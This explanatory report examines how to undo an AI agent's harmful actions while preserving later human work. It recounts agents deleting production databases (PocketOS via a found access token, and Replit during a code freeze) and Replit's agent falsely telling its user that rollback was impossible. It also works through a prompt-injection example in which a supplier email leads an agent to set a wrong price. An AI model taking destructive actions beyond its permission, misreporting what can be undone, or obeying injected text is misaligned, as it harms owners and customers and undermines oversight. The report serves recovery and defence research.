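# Undoing a misbehaving AI agent's actions while keeping later human work

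## What selective repair is and why agents may need it

Selective repair aims to restore a computer system to the state it would be in if harmful actions had never happened but legitimate ones had. Security researchers developed it for recovering from break-ins. A repair system such as Retro records what a computer does, and after an attack an administrator uses the record to undo the attacker's actions and rerun the legitimate actions they affected. An AI agent can do similar damage without breaking in, because its owner gave it access. Most of its work is fine, and by the time anyone notices the harmful part, other people may have built on it. How far selective repair can remove an agent's harmful actions and keep the rest is an open question.

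An agent here is a language model that acts on files, programs and services by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does the rest. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. This includes the user's request, standing instructions, earlier messages and the contents of any file the agent has opened. When the output contains a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside the model, the harness runs the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Updating a price list might take a dozen such rounds.

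An agent reads a stranger's email in the same context as its owner's instructions, so the model may treat text in the email as an instruction too. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, calls this instruction–data confusion. It lets an outsider steer an agent without logging in. Agents also do harm with no outsider involved, as a small software company found in the spring of 2026.

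### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its user to delete volumes. Railway, the company that hosted the database, carried out the valid request without asking for confirmation.

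The volume held both live data and the recent backups. Railway's *Postgres backups and restores* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The newest copy Crane could get was three months old, so PocketOS restored that one. On Saturday morning, people came to rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the card processor. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

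Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway keeps a second set of "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. In Railway's own post on the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that the customer now had all its data.

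The incident ended well in that an old copy turned out to exist, but it left a smaller problem that no backup can solve. By Sunday there were two versions of the database, one from Friday afternoon and one made up of the three-month-old copy plus a weekend of bookings that people had pieced together by hand. Any reservation a rental firm took on Saturday would have existed only in the second version, so restoring only Friday's would have thrown away the weekend's work. Abdelwahab does not describe how the two were combined.

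A law professor suffered a loss similar to PocketOS's when an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

### Rollback, repair, compensation and prevention

PocketOS did a full rollback on the Saturday. A full rollback returns everything to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of state at one moment, and discards all later changes, good and bad. According to documentation from Replit, a company whose agent builds software for its users, a rollback discards "all changes made after that point", including the user's own edits, database changes and the agent's conversation (quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, 2025).

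In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during a freeze on code changes. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later reported that it had worked, in posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* (2025). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the exact method is a little unclear, but the data was recovered. Evidently, an agent's own account of what can be undone is unreliable.

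Full rollback works well when someone notices the harm at once. It requires a copy from before the harm, but no understanding of what went wrong. The longer the delay, the more work people lose, because rollback also erases whatever they have done since the copy was made.

Selective repair tries to undo an agent's harmful actions while keeping later human work, which requires far more information than rolling everything back. Somebody has to decide which recorded action or input was the source of the harm (the root action) and then find everything that depended on it. Dependence here means influence, whether or not the influence was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record agent runs, draws this distinction: a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Checking an agent's answer means looking for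 what supports it, but a repair has to trace everything that caused it, including causes that should have had no influence.

Neither method can undo every effect. For example, nobody can unsend an email or make a customer forget a wrong price. The only option then is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect, such as a refund or a correction notice. The original action stays in the history, followed by the compensating one. A selective repair can include compensating actions, and in most office work it will have to.

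Most of the effort after PocketOS went into prevention. Crane asked for five changes: confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, tokens limited to particular operations, backups kept apart from the data, published recovery times, and safety rules enforced by something other than the model. Railway replied that narrower tokens already existed, though Abdelwahab conceded that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway also changed its programming interface so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, and customers can reverse them until then. That delay would have saved PocketOS, but it would not help when an agent writes a wrong number into a file, because the write looks like any other and nobody thinks to reverse it within two days. None of Crane's five requests deals with that case either. The two that concern recovery would make restoring an old copy faster and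 more reliable, but the later work would still be lost.

### One wrong price, five hours later

A small example shows where the approaches differ. A company keeps its prices in a shared file. At 08:00, item B costs 40 and item C costs 12, and a checkpoint records that state.

- 09:00: an agent reads a supplier's email that holds a false instruction, and changes B from 40 to 4.
- 09:05: the agent correctly changes C from 12 to 13.
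- 11:00: Maria, a colleague, adds item D at 20.
- 12:00: a script totals an order of 10 B and 5 C. It computes 10 × 4 + 5 × 13 = 105. The right total is 10 × 40 + 5 × 13 = 465.
- 12:05: the agent reads the total and emails the customer a quote for 105.
- 14:00: Maria books a delivery because of the quote.

Shortly afterwards somebody spots the price of B.

Full rollback to 08:00 restores B to 40, but it also returns C to its outdated value of 12 and removes Maria's item D. The false total disappears, but anyone who reruns the script on the restored file gets 10 × 40 + 5 × 12 = 460, which is also wrong and harder to notice because it is off by only 5. The rollback changes nothing outside the company, so the customer still has a quote for 105 and the delivery firm still has a booking. If Maria's record of the booking was in the restored system, the rollback erased it, and nobody will be expecting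 the van. PocketOS had the same problem with Stripe, which kept charging customers who were no longer in the restored database.

Reversing only the bad edit corrects the file but not what was computed from it while it was wrong. B goes to 40, C stays at 13 and D remains, but the total of 105, the quote and the booking based on that quote are still wrong. The supplier's email may also still be in the agent's context or in notes it keeps between sessions, in which case the agent could make the same edit again.

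| | After 14:00, no repair | Full rollback to 08:00 | Reversing only the 09:00 edit | Complete selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of B | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Price of C | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Item D | 20 | missing | 20 | 20 |
| Order total | 105 | none; 460 if run again | 105 | 465 |
| Quote the customer holds | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105, then a correction to 465 |
| Delivery | booked | booked, record perhaps lost | booked | Maria decides, knowing the right total |
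| False instruction | within the agent's reach | may return if the email is still in the inbox | within the agent's reach | out of the agent's reach |

A complete selective repair has to produce the last column, and some rows are much harder than others. The prices are simple bookkeeping. The total is nearly as easy, since a script given the right prices will return 465 every time. The quote is harder because the agent wrote it, and a model asked again may word the email differently or take a different step. The first email has also already gone out, so the repair must send a correction. If the customer has already accepted 105, no technical operation can settle who bears the missing 360.

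Maria's booking is even harder to repair. She acted on a false figure, and because she is a person, no system can rerun her decision to see what she would have done with a total of 465. She might have booked the same van. A repair system can at most notify her that the quote was wrong and leave the choice to her.

Even the edit to item C is hard to classify. The agent made it at 09:05, with the supplier's email still in its context. A strict rule that treats anything exposed to the false instruction as suspect would flag C's correct price along with B's wrong one. A looser rule would keep C, but in another case it would also keep a second bad edit caused by the same email. The same agent edited B and C using the same valid permissions, and nothing in the file distinguishes the bad edit from the good one.

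### Recovery in the research literature

Research on agents has paid little attention to any of this. Two reviews from 2026 give a rough measure, and they count different things.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry state from one session to the next, such as memories, task lists, permissions and records of commitments. Nearly all the works date from 2023 onwards, and the survey coded them by the operations each one covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored state and 200 cover writing it, but only 27, about 6 percent, offer any way to roll back decisions that the state affected. That figure combines three different operations: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect already committed outside, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly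 an overcount for the last of these. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, or what resources it requires. Several rounds of the search deliberately targeted rollback and related subjects, so if anything the corpus contains more of such work than a neutral sample would.

Truong-Le and colleagues extracted 452 safeguards from 98 sources gathered up to July 2026 and sorted them by what each one does. Of these, 247 are preventive, 141 detect attacks, and 48 provide containment, which limits how much a successful attack can reach. Only 2 are classed as recovery, which covers logging, revoking access, notifying those affected and procedures for responding to an incident. It excludes cleaning a poisoned memory and rolling back a bad software component, which fall under "corrective", a category with 14 entries. The fairer figure for repair is therefore the two categories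 combined, 16 of 452, or about 3.5 percent. The boundaries between categories are also imprecise. Before settling their differences, the two coders agreed on a safeguard's type in 69 percent of the cases they could compare.

The second catalogue covers malicious attacks, such as the supplier's false instruction, but not ordinary model errors, such as the PocketOS deletion. Neither review measures what commercial products offer. Full rollback is fairly common among those products, and Replit and Railway both sell it. Neither review counts selective repair separately, but its share of the work they cover can't exceed these figures and is probably much smaller.

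## How Retro repairs a computer after an intrusion

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues at MIT, 2010) presents Retro, a research system for Linux that performs selective repair on a single computer. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's first action, Retro can repair the file system using only a record of what each action read, what it changed and how to run it again. It doesn't need information about what anyone intended. An agent's harness could in principle record the same things.

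### The action history graph

Retro keeps its record in an action history graph. The graph contains data objects, such as files, which hold state, and actor objects, such as processes (running programs), which perform actions. An actor's history is a series of actions, each linked to the objects it read and those it changed. Retro orders all the actions by time.

Objects also have checkpoints. File checkpoints come from snapshots of the file system, taken perhaps once a day. A process has only one checkpoint, its starting state, because saving a process partway through is difficult. Retro can therefore rerun a program only from the beginning.

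Retro does most of its recording in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs normally read files and use the network by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. Retro logs each relevant call with its arguments and result. For data read from files, it stores only a short fingerprint, which is enough to tell later whether the data would be the same.

Repair relies on four operations:

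- **rollback** returns an object to a checkpoint. For a file, this means restoring the saved copy. For a process, it means setting up a fresh copy, paused at the start.
- **redo** runs an action again with whatever its inputs now contain, and updates its outputs.
- **equiv** is the equivalence check. It compares an action's inputs after repair with its original inputs. For a file read, it checks whether the same position in the file holds the same data.
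- **connect** adds links to objects that an action touches only in the repaired history. For example, a program may have looked for a missing file that the repair has since restored, so the program now depends on that file. The operation never removes a link, so Retro keeps track of everything the action touched the first time.

Each type of object has its own manager, a component that carries out these operations. The repair algorithm is generic, and Kim and colleagues planned further managers for databases, web servers and web browsers. Someone could also write a manager for an agent's tool calls, provided all four operations make sense for them.

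### The repair loop

A repair proceeds as follows.

1. Replace the root action with a harmless one. An unwanted file write becomes a write of zero bytes, and the launch of a malicious program becomes the launch of a program that does nothing.
2. Roll back whatever the root action changed to a checkpoint from before it.
3. Look at every object under repair, and pick the earliest action that read or changed one of them and that the loop has not yet dealt with.
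4. Run the equivalence check on that action. If its inputs are the same as before and none of its outputs needs rebuilding, skip it.
5. Otherwise, roll back the action's inputs, outputs and actor as far as necessary and run the action again. Anything it changes joins the objects under repair.
6. Return to step 3 until no actions remain.

Step 4 includes the condition about outputs because rolling back a file also removes legitimate writes to it. Retro has to repeat those writes even if they haven't changed. It can usually do this without rerunning the programs that made them, because the log contains the data they wrote.

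Because the loop works in chronological order, an action's inputs are already repaired when the loop reaches it, and the administrator doesn't have to list everything the attacker did. If the root action is the connection the attacker used to get in, the commands that came through it disappear too.

### Running the loop on the wrong price

In this version of the price-file example, the root action is the 09:00 write, which wrongly set item B to 4. The agent is an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input, and everything runs on one machine. Changing a price overwrites only that price, Maria's edit adds a line at the end of the file, and the agent starts a new process for the quote. Retro first returns the file to its 08:00 checkpoint, where B is 40, C is 12 and D doesn't exist.

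| Original action | Its inputs after repair | What Retro does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, agent sets B to 4 | root action | writes nothing | B stays at 40 |
| 09:05, agent sets C to 13 | same | repeats the write to rebuild the file | C is 13 |
| 11:00, Maria adds D | same | repeats the write to rebuild the file | D is 20 |
| 12:00, script totals the order | B is 40 instead of 4 | reruns the script | total is 465 |
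| 12:05, agent emails the quote | total is 465 instead of 105 | reruns the agent, then stops at the changed email | a person decides what to send |
| 14:00, Maria books a delivery | quote is 465 instead of 105 | flags the change | a person decides about the booking |

The repair corrects the file and the total and keeps Maria's item. But the supplier's email is still in the inbox, because the repair started from the write and not from the email that caused it. If Retro has to rerun the agent's morning process during the repair, it must start from the beginning, so the agent will read the email again and try to set B to 4 again. Replacing the bad write with a harmless write of zero bytes could trigger such a rerun, because it returns a different byte count to the program. Kim and colleagues also use a single bad write to illustrate their graph, but they note that the real root action would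 probably be the network connection behind it.

Taking the email as the root action works better. Retro would remove the email's contents and rerun the morning process without them. If the process were an ordinary program, whether it set C to 13 again would show whether that edit depended on the false instruction. The main attraction of re-execution is that no one has to classify the edit in advance, but this works only if the rerun reliably shows what the program would have done without the email.

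The example also simplified Maria's edit. Many editors save the whole file. If hers did, her 11:00 save would contain both her new item and the false price of B, and repeating it exactly would restore the false price. Retro would detect that her editor had originally read different contents, but it could only restart the editor and try to apply her old actions to the new contents. Kim (2014) calls this kind of mismatch a conflict in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, a doctoral thesis on Retro. When Retro can't resolve a conflict automatically, it asks a person.

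### Limiting how much has to run again

Dependencies spread quickly through a computer. Every login on a typical Linux machine reads the password file, so if an attacker adds an account to that file, every later login depends on that change. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier system, Taser, that followed these dependencies without rerunning programs, so it had to choose between losing more legitimate work and missing more damage.

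Retro reduces false dependencies by splitting a file or process into smaller parts in the graph, which is called refinement. When Alice logs in, the login server calls a library function that searches the password file and returns only her entry. Retro records that function call as a separate actor. After removing Eve's account, it reruns the search, gets the same entry for Alice, and so doesn't rerun the rest of her login. Retro also splits directories, with a separate object for each file name, so that the many programs using the shared directory for temporary files don't all appear to depend on one another.

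With a suitable manager for the price file, a program that had looked up only item C after 09:05 would get 13 in both histories, so Retro could skip rerunning it. But someone has to write that manager, and Retro relies on it being correct. If an attacker changed a directory without going through its manager, Retro uses the coarser record of system calls instead, which is safer but means rerunning more.

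Retro does have to rerun some programs, using a technique called shepherded re-execution. It runs the program under a debugging interface, pauses it at each system call, and compares the call with the original record. In one test, the attacker, Eve, had added a line to a document-conversion script so that it also started her malicious program. Retro restored the script and repeated every run of it. The restored script launched the usual typesetting programs with the same arguments as before, so Retro didn't need to rerun them. The script no longer launched Eve's program, so Retro removed that program's effects.

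A rerun may also make new calls or make them in a different order. Retro uses simple heuristics to match the rerun's calls to the original ones. A poor match causes extra rerunning but doesn't make the repair incorrect. However, Kim and colleagues needed a special rule for one command, which gave a new user a different ID number when it ran again.

### Output that has already left the machine

Retro can't change what somebody has already seen on a screen. It records the text sent to each user's terminal, and if the repaired text differs, it emails the user a comparison of the two versions. If Maria had read the quote in a terminal, she would get an email showing 105 replaced by 465. This is a fairly weak compensating action, because the user learns what was wrong but has to work out what to do about it.

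Network traffic is harder because another computer has already responded to it. When a rerun program tries to send something different from the original, Retro offers three choices:

- Ignore the difference. This is right for the attacker's own connections, which nobody wants to restore.
- Send the new data and wait for a reply. This suits requests that are safe to repeat, such as looking up the address of a website.
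- Have a person deal with it by hand.

None of these options automatically produces the right correction for the customer. Ignoring the difference leaves the customer with a quote for 105. Sending the new data delivers a second quote, for 465, without explaining how it relates to the first. Otherwise, somebody has to write to the customer. An application can supply its own compensating action, such as a standard correction notice, but only if its developer wrote one beforehand.

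### Results on ten attacks

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Two came from a honeypot, a machine that accepted any administrator password and was left open to attackers for three weeks. They designed another two to be especially hard for Retro and took the other six from the tests of Taser. After each of the honeypot attacks and the two they designed, an administrator created an account for a user named Alice, who then logged in and edited a document. Retro removed every attack's effects and preserved the legitimate changes.

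The Retro paper reports that six repairs needed no user input. Two needed a user to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work manually. The individual results suggest that only five needed no input, because recovering from a changed administrator password also required a user to answer one question.

One of the Taser scenarios closely resembles the price example. An attacker altered records in a database, and a legitimate user later ran a script that updated other records. Retro rolled back the database file and reran the script without human help.

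The four attacks from the honeypot and the purpose-built tests show how much the equivalence checks contribute. The table lists how many processes, library function calls and files Retro had to repair. The ordinary work running alongside the attacks involved 1,261 of these items.

| Attack | With equivalence checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changed administrator password | 7 | 724 |
| Erased traces from system logs | 99 | 100 |
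| Eve's account, backdoors and altered script | 190 | 874 |
| Trojaned login server | 880 | 880 |

In the first case, the checks eliminated about 99 percent of the repair work. They eliminated almost none of it after the log-erasing attack, because nearly everything that attack touched needed repair.

In the last case they didn't help at all. The attacker had replaced the server program that handles remote logins, so every later session had run through a malicious program, even though users noticed nothing unusual. Retro couldn't rerun those sessions automatically, because part of each had run on the user's own computer and a new session would use new encryption keys. Instead, it prompted the administrator to redo each one by hand. The test involved only three such prompts, but Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system, where an administrator might instead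 check the files that each session had touched. An agent that handles work for a whole office could create the same problem if a false instruction got into its standing instructions, because everything it did afterwards would depend on that instruction.

Retro's recording slowed the computer by 35 to 127 percent and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The low figures come from a conference paper submission website under the load from the half hour before a deadline, and the high ones from deliberately extreme workloads, such as continuously rebuilding the Linux kernel. Adding a spare processor core removed much of the slowdown, and nearly all of it for the conference site. A 2 TB disk can hold more than a year of logs at 4 GB a day, but only about two weeks at the highest rate.

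Repair time depended mostly on how much the attack had affected. Fixing one bad line in a log file took 0.3 seconds when the record contained little else, and only 4.7 seconds when the record was about 10,000 times larger.

### Assumptions that an agent strains

Retro needs an administrator to identify the root action. It includes a tool for tracing symptoms back through the graph, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding the root action can be difficult. It is much harder when an agent made the changes, as the look-alike edits to B and C show.

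Retro also assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with its logs and checkpoints, the kernel or the file system. An agent running as an ordinary user would have trouble altering any of these, but agents often have wider access than their owners realise. The PocketOS agent, for example, could delete the recent backups as well as the live database. So the assumption is reasonable for agents only if the owner stores the logs and checkpoints where the agent has no permission to change or delete them.

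Retro can repair harm only if someone detects it before Retro deletes the relevant logs to free space. Detecting harm in time usually isn't much harder with agents, although a false item in an agent's memory could go unused for months before causing visible damage. Retro also assumes that people notice attacks with wide-ranging effects promptly, because otherwise it has to rerun much of the system, and that assumption is less safe for a widely used agent.

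Retro's assumption about replay is the hardest one for agents to meet. Kim writes that the approach works where the system captures all dependencies and actions are "faithfully replayable", meaning that replaying an action gives essentially the same result. A model may give a different answer to the same context. For most agents, the model also runs on another company's servers, so every round of the agent's loop sends data over the network. If the 12:05 task runs again with a total of 465, the context sent to the model changes, so Retro would stop to ask the administrator what to do. It might stop again at each later round. Kim considers Retro a poor fit for systems with much user interaction or many outside dependencies, and agents tend to have both.

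Kim also came to think that Retro changes the live system too aggressively. The thesis proposes showing the user an editable recovery plan and leaving current files alone until the user explicitly merges the repaired state.

### Extending repair beyond one machine: Dare and Aire

*Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, 2012) describes an early prototype, Dare, that extends Retro to a group of machines with the same owner. Each machine keeps its own action history graph, and Dare attaches a random token to every network connection so that it can match the two ends. When a repair changes what one machine sent, its repair software sends the other machine a request to roll back that connection and rerun whatever used it. If the data sent is the same as before, Dare replays the recorded reply without involving the other machine.

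Retro can restart a process only from its beginning, which is a problem for servers because they can run for months. Dare lets developers mark points where a server is idle between requests, so that a repair can start there. In a test with two machines and ten legitimate logins, this cut the repair time from 3.7 seconds to 0.44. An agent's harness might provide similar restart points between tasks, as long as nothing from the earlier task carries over in the agent's context or memory.

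Dare requires every machine to run its software and accept repair orders from the others. It also doesn't track stolen passwords, so an administrator has to identify every misuse of one. The access token that the PocketOS agent found would raise a similar problem.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Aire, a system for repairing web services that have different owners and can't be expected to follow one another's instructions. Each service repairs itself using an approach based on Warp, an earlier system for single web applications described in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues). It then sends messages asking other services to replace or delete a past request, insert a request that should have happened, or accept a corrected response. If a service is offline, messages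 for it wait in a queue while the others continue.

A participating service has several obligations:

- It must run Aire, log its requests and database changes, and give each request and response an identifier that other services can refer to later.
- It must decide who may change its past. Otherwise the repair system would itself be a way to attack it.
- It needs a way to handle repair messages that fail, for instance by asking a user to log in again when the original authorisation has expired.
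- It must keep working while some services are repaired and others are not. Chandra and colleagues ask developers to treat a repair as if another user were making ordinary changes at that moment.
- If it promises users a permanent version history, it has to support branches, so that a repair can add a corrected line of versions without erasing the old one.

These demands were modest for the tested applications, each of which needed fewer than 100 lines of changes to its server code. In the main test, an administrator's mistake in a login service let an attacker pose as another user on a question-and-answer site and post code, which the site copied to a third service. Cancelling the administrator's mistake removed the attacker's post and the copied code. The question-and-answer site reran 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original run. The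 site had already sent a daily summary containing the attacker's question, so Aire gave its administrator a corrected version. Aire added 19 to 30 percent more processing to normal operation.

Aire's guarantee that repairs eventually finish depends on deterministic re-execution. Each service records sources of randomness and replays them, so that a rerun doesn't keep changing messages it has already corrected. An agent that produced a new answer on every rerun could keep sending new corrections to the services it had used.

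Aire also can't undo a leak of information or repair a service that doesn't run Aire. In the price example, it could correct the total in the delivery firm's booking system if the firm had installed Aire and accepted the change. For the customer's mailbox, it could only notify an administrator that a correction was still needed.

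## Recording what an agent read, decided and changed

Retro decides what to rerun by comparing what each program read before and after a repair. To do the same for an agent, a repair system needs a record of everything the model received each time it ran, and of everything that the agent, other programs and people changed. Existing tools together capture much of this. It is harder to determine which parts of the input text affected the model's output, because the record doesn't show this.

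### What an agent's history graph must hold

An agent's action history graph needs an entry for every model call, every tool call and every change to an object the agent used. The table shows these entries for the correct 09:05 edit in the price example, assuming the owner had asked for item C to be raised to 13.

| What to record | For the 09:05 edit |
|---|---|
| Exact context of the model call | the owner's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the supplier's email, and the earlier edit to B with its result |
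| Output | a request to set C to 13 |
| Model version and settings | the model's name and version, and the settings that control how random its output is |
| Tool call and result | the price tool's arguments and its reply |
| Versions of objects read or written | the price file with C at 12, then with C at 13 |
| Changes by people and other programs | Maria's 11:00 edit, with the version she started from, and the 12:00 script's read of the file |

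A saved conversation isn't enough to reconstruct what the model read. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. When its context fills up, the harness replaces old tool results with a short marker, moves large outputs to a file and eventually has a model summarise earlier messages. The text the model received late in a session can therefore differ a lot from the transcript. By default, OpenDev saves the conversation only every five turns, and it doesn't save the messages of subagents, agents the main agent starts for part of a task. Bui also found that model providers add their own text, such as safety instructions, that isn't visible to the harness. In practice, the best available record is the exact request the harness sent.

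The links between entries also matter, because they help explain why an agent acted. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may delete a file because its user asked it to or because a poisoned document misled it, and a system log records the same deletion in both cases. Their graph therefore connects each action to the goals, context and stated reasoning that preceded it. But stated reasoning is weak evidence. As Wang and colleagues note, it is more text from the model, not an observation of how the model reached its output, so a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. A harness can log that a model call received an input and produced an output, but whether the output depended on that input must always be inferred.

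### One email makes the rest of the session suspect

Formally, every output depends on the whole context. If the context consists of items m₁ to mₖ, the strict rule is:

suspect(output) = suspect(m₁) or suspect(m₂) or … or suspect(mₖ)

Each of the agent's outputs joins the context for the next round, along with the result of any tool call. If one item is suspect, every later output in that session is suspect too, but everything before it is unaffected.

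The correct 09:05 edit to C is therefore suspect, even if the agent copied 13 directly from the owner's request. The equivalence check doesn't help, because removing the email changes the input to the 09:05 model call, so the repair would have to run the model again. A context is also much harder to split into smaller parts than Retro's files and processes, because the model processes it as one stream of text in which sources can mix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts to track separately as an unsolved challenge.

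The suspect label also spreads through files. It passes to every program that reads the price file, then to every program that reads those programs' output, until it covers nearly everything and no longer helps separate good work from bad. Security researchers call this label explosion. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the strict rule as sound but possibly too conservative. Excess suspicion makes a system that blocks actions refuse some legitimate requests, but it makes a repair system rerun a day of good work or flag it as suspect.

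### Ways to narrow the dependency

**Declared sources.** A harness can make the model state where each argument of a tool call came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) does this by adding fields to every tool's description. For each argument, the model lists its sources and labels the value as copied word for word, derived or generated. The harness removes these fields before it runs the tool. In the price example, the model might label 13 as copied from the owner's request, and the harness could check that the number appears there.

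The declaration can be false because the model that reports the sources is the same one that may have followed the bad instruction. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports are not always reliable and that their text checks only reduce the problem. A true declaration can also mislead, because it explains the value 13 but not the decision to edit C at that moment, which the email might have prompted.

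**Separate contexts.** The harness can give each subtask its own context, so that one model call reads the supplier's email and another updates C without seeing it. The edit to C is then clean if the decision to make it also came from a clean context. *SPA* (2026) sets out the two rules this requires. An isolated model's output is suspect if its inputs are, and a step is suspect if the decision that caused it to run is. A harness that ignores either rule will miss influence, for instance when the email-reading subtask returns a false summary and the main agent acts on it.

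Strict separation also prevents some useful work, because many tasks require an agent to read something before deciding what to do. Sequeira and Iqbal tested CaMeL, a system that keeps the planning model away from untrusted text, and found that it blocked 99.3 percent of attacks but let only 31 percent of legitimate runs finish. They were comparing it with their own system on tasks that leave many details to untrusted files, so CaMeL may let more legitimate runs finish on other tasks.

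**Removing an input.** The most direct test is to delete the email from the 09:05 context, run the model again several times and see whether it still sets C to 13. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to search agents. It deletes one document from a list of results and replays the run from that point, with everything earlier unchanged.

If only the email is deleted, the context still contains the agent's request to set B to 4, which carries the same false price. Deleting the request as well makes the context even less like any that actually occurred. If two emails contain the same false instruction, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both wrongly appear harmless. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that use Shapley values to detect such overlaps. A Shapley value averages an item's effect over every combination of the other items. Each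 added item doubles the number of combinations, so in a long context a repair system could only sample them.

Randomness makes the results harder to interpret. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that if a replay changes one step, all the later steps also make fresh random choices. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows the consequences in an artificial four-step run where the true influences are known. One step retrieves a value x, either 0 or 1. A later step copies x 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of x and the later step's value, and the other two steps have no effect on it.

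- If the later steps draw fresh random numbers, an irrelevant step before the retrieval gets exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval itself, because testing that step also redraws x.
- If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, irrelevant steps correctly get zero. But in the one run in ten where the later step reverses x, the outcome is (x + (1 − x)) / 2 = ½ whatever x is, so the retrieval also gets zero. With the later step held at its original value, the retrieval's effect is 0.25 in size.

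So a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that an input had no influence. Mahale doesn't say how often this cancellation happens in real agents.

**Estimates without reruns.** Two methods avoid the reruns but introduce their own errors. The first, used by *LMLineage* (2026), matches each sentence of output to the input passages closest to it in meaning. This can catch a paraphrase, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that untrusted text can also steer an agent's choice of a later tool without leaving any of its content in the output. The second method has a model predict what would have happened without an input. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested a related shortcut on teams of agents and found that predictions of how well a team would do without one member were generally too high compared with actually removing it.

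None of these methods can prove that the edit to C was independent of the email. A repair system could still use the strict rule to find every action the email might have affected, then use the narrower evidence to decide which to examine first.

### Where to record

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | context, outputs, tool calls and results | what a shell command does after it starts; changes by people and other programs |
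| Proxy between the harness and its tools | requests and replies, whichever harness sends them | the context; anything that bypasses the proxy; later effects inside the service |
| File system | file changes, whichever command makes them | the reason for a change; effects on outside services |
| Operating system | processes, files and network connections, including ones that outlast the agent | the meaning of an action, unless it also captures the model's traffic; effects on other computers |

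OpenDev shows why the harness alone is not enough. Its undo log records each file that the agent creates, modifies or deletes through the harness's own tools, with the time and the file's earlier contents. The undo command reverses the latest entry. The working list holds only the latest 50 operations. OpenDev also saves a copy to disk, but the agent continues if that write fails.

The undo log doesn't record the side effects of shell commands. For example, installing a software package with `npm install` may also change a file that lists exact package versions. Bui therefore added a shadow repository in Git, a version-control program that stores successive states of a set of files. The shadow repository's history is separate from the user's. After every step that modifies files, OpenDev saves the state of the whole project there, so it can restore a file no matter which command changed it.

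The shadow repository covers only the project folder and skips files that the user has told Git to ignore, which often include settings and credentials. A scheduled clean-up removes unneeded snapshots after seven days. The repository also compares states without recording who made the changes, so if Maria edits a file while the agent is working, her change and the agent's can land in the same snapshot. That is acceptable for undoing the last few minutes, but selective repair requires telling the two changes apart.

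Recording in the operating system can capture effects that a harness log misses. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that captures an agent's encrypted traffic with its model alongside the system calls on the same machine. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to effects that appear after the agent has finished. In one test, an agent adds a malicious script to the computer's hourly schedule. An hour later the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. A harness log contains the original request but not the connection, which an ordinary system log records but can't link to the request. AgentLoupe gives each new prompt an identifier and attaches it to the processes, files and connections that follow, so the scheduler picks up the identifier when it opens the script.

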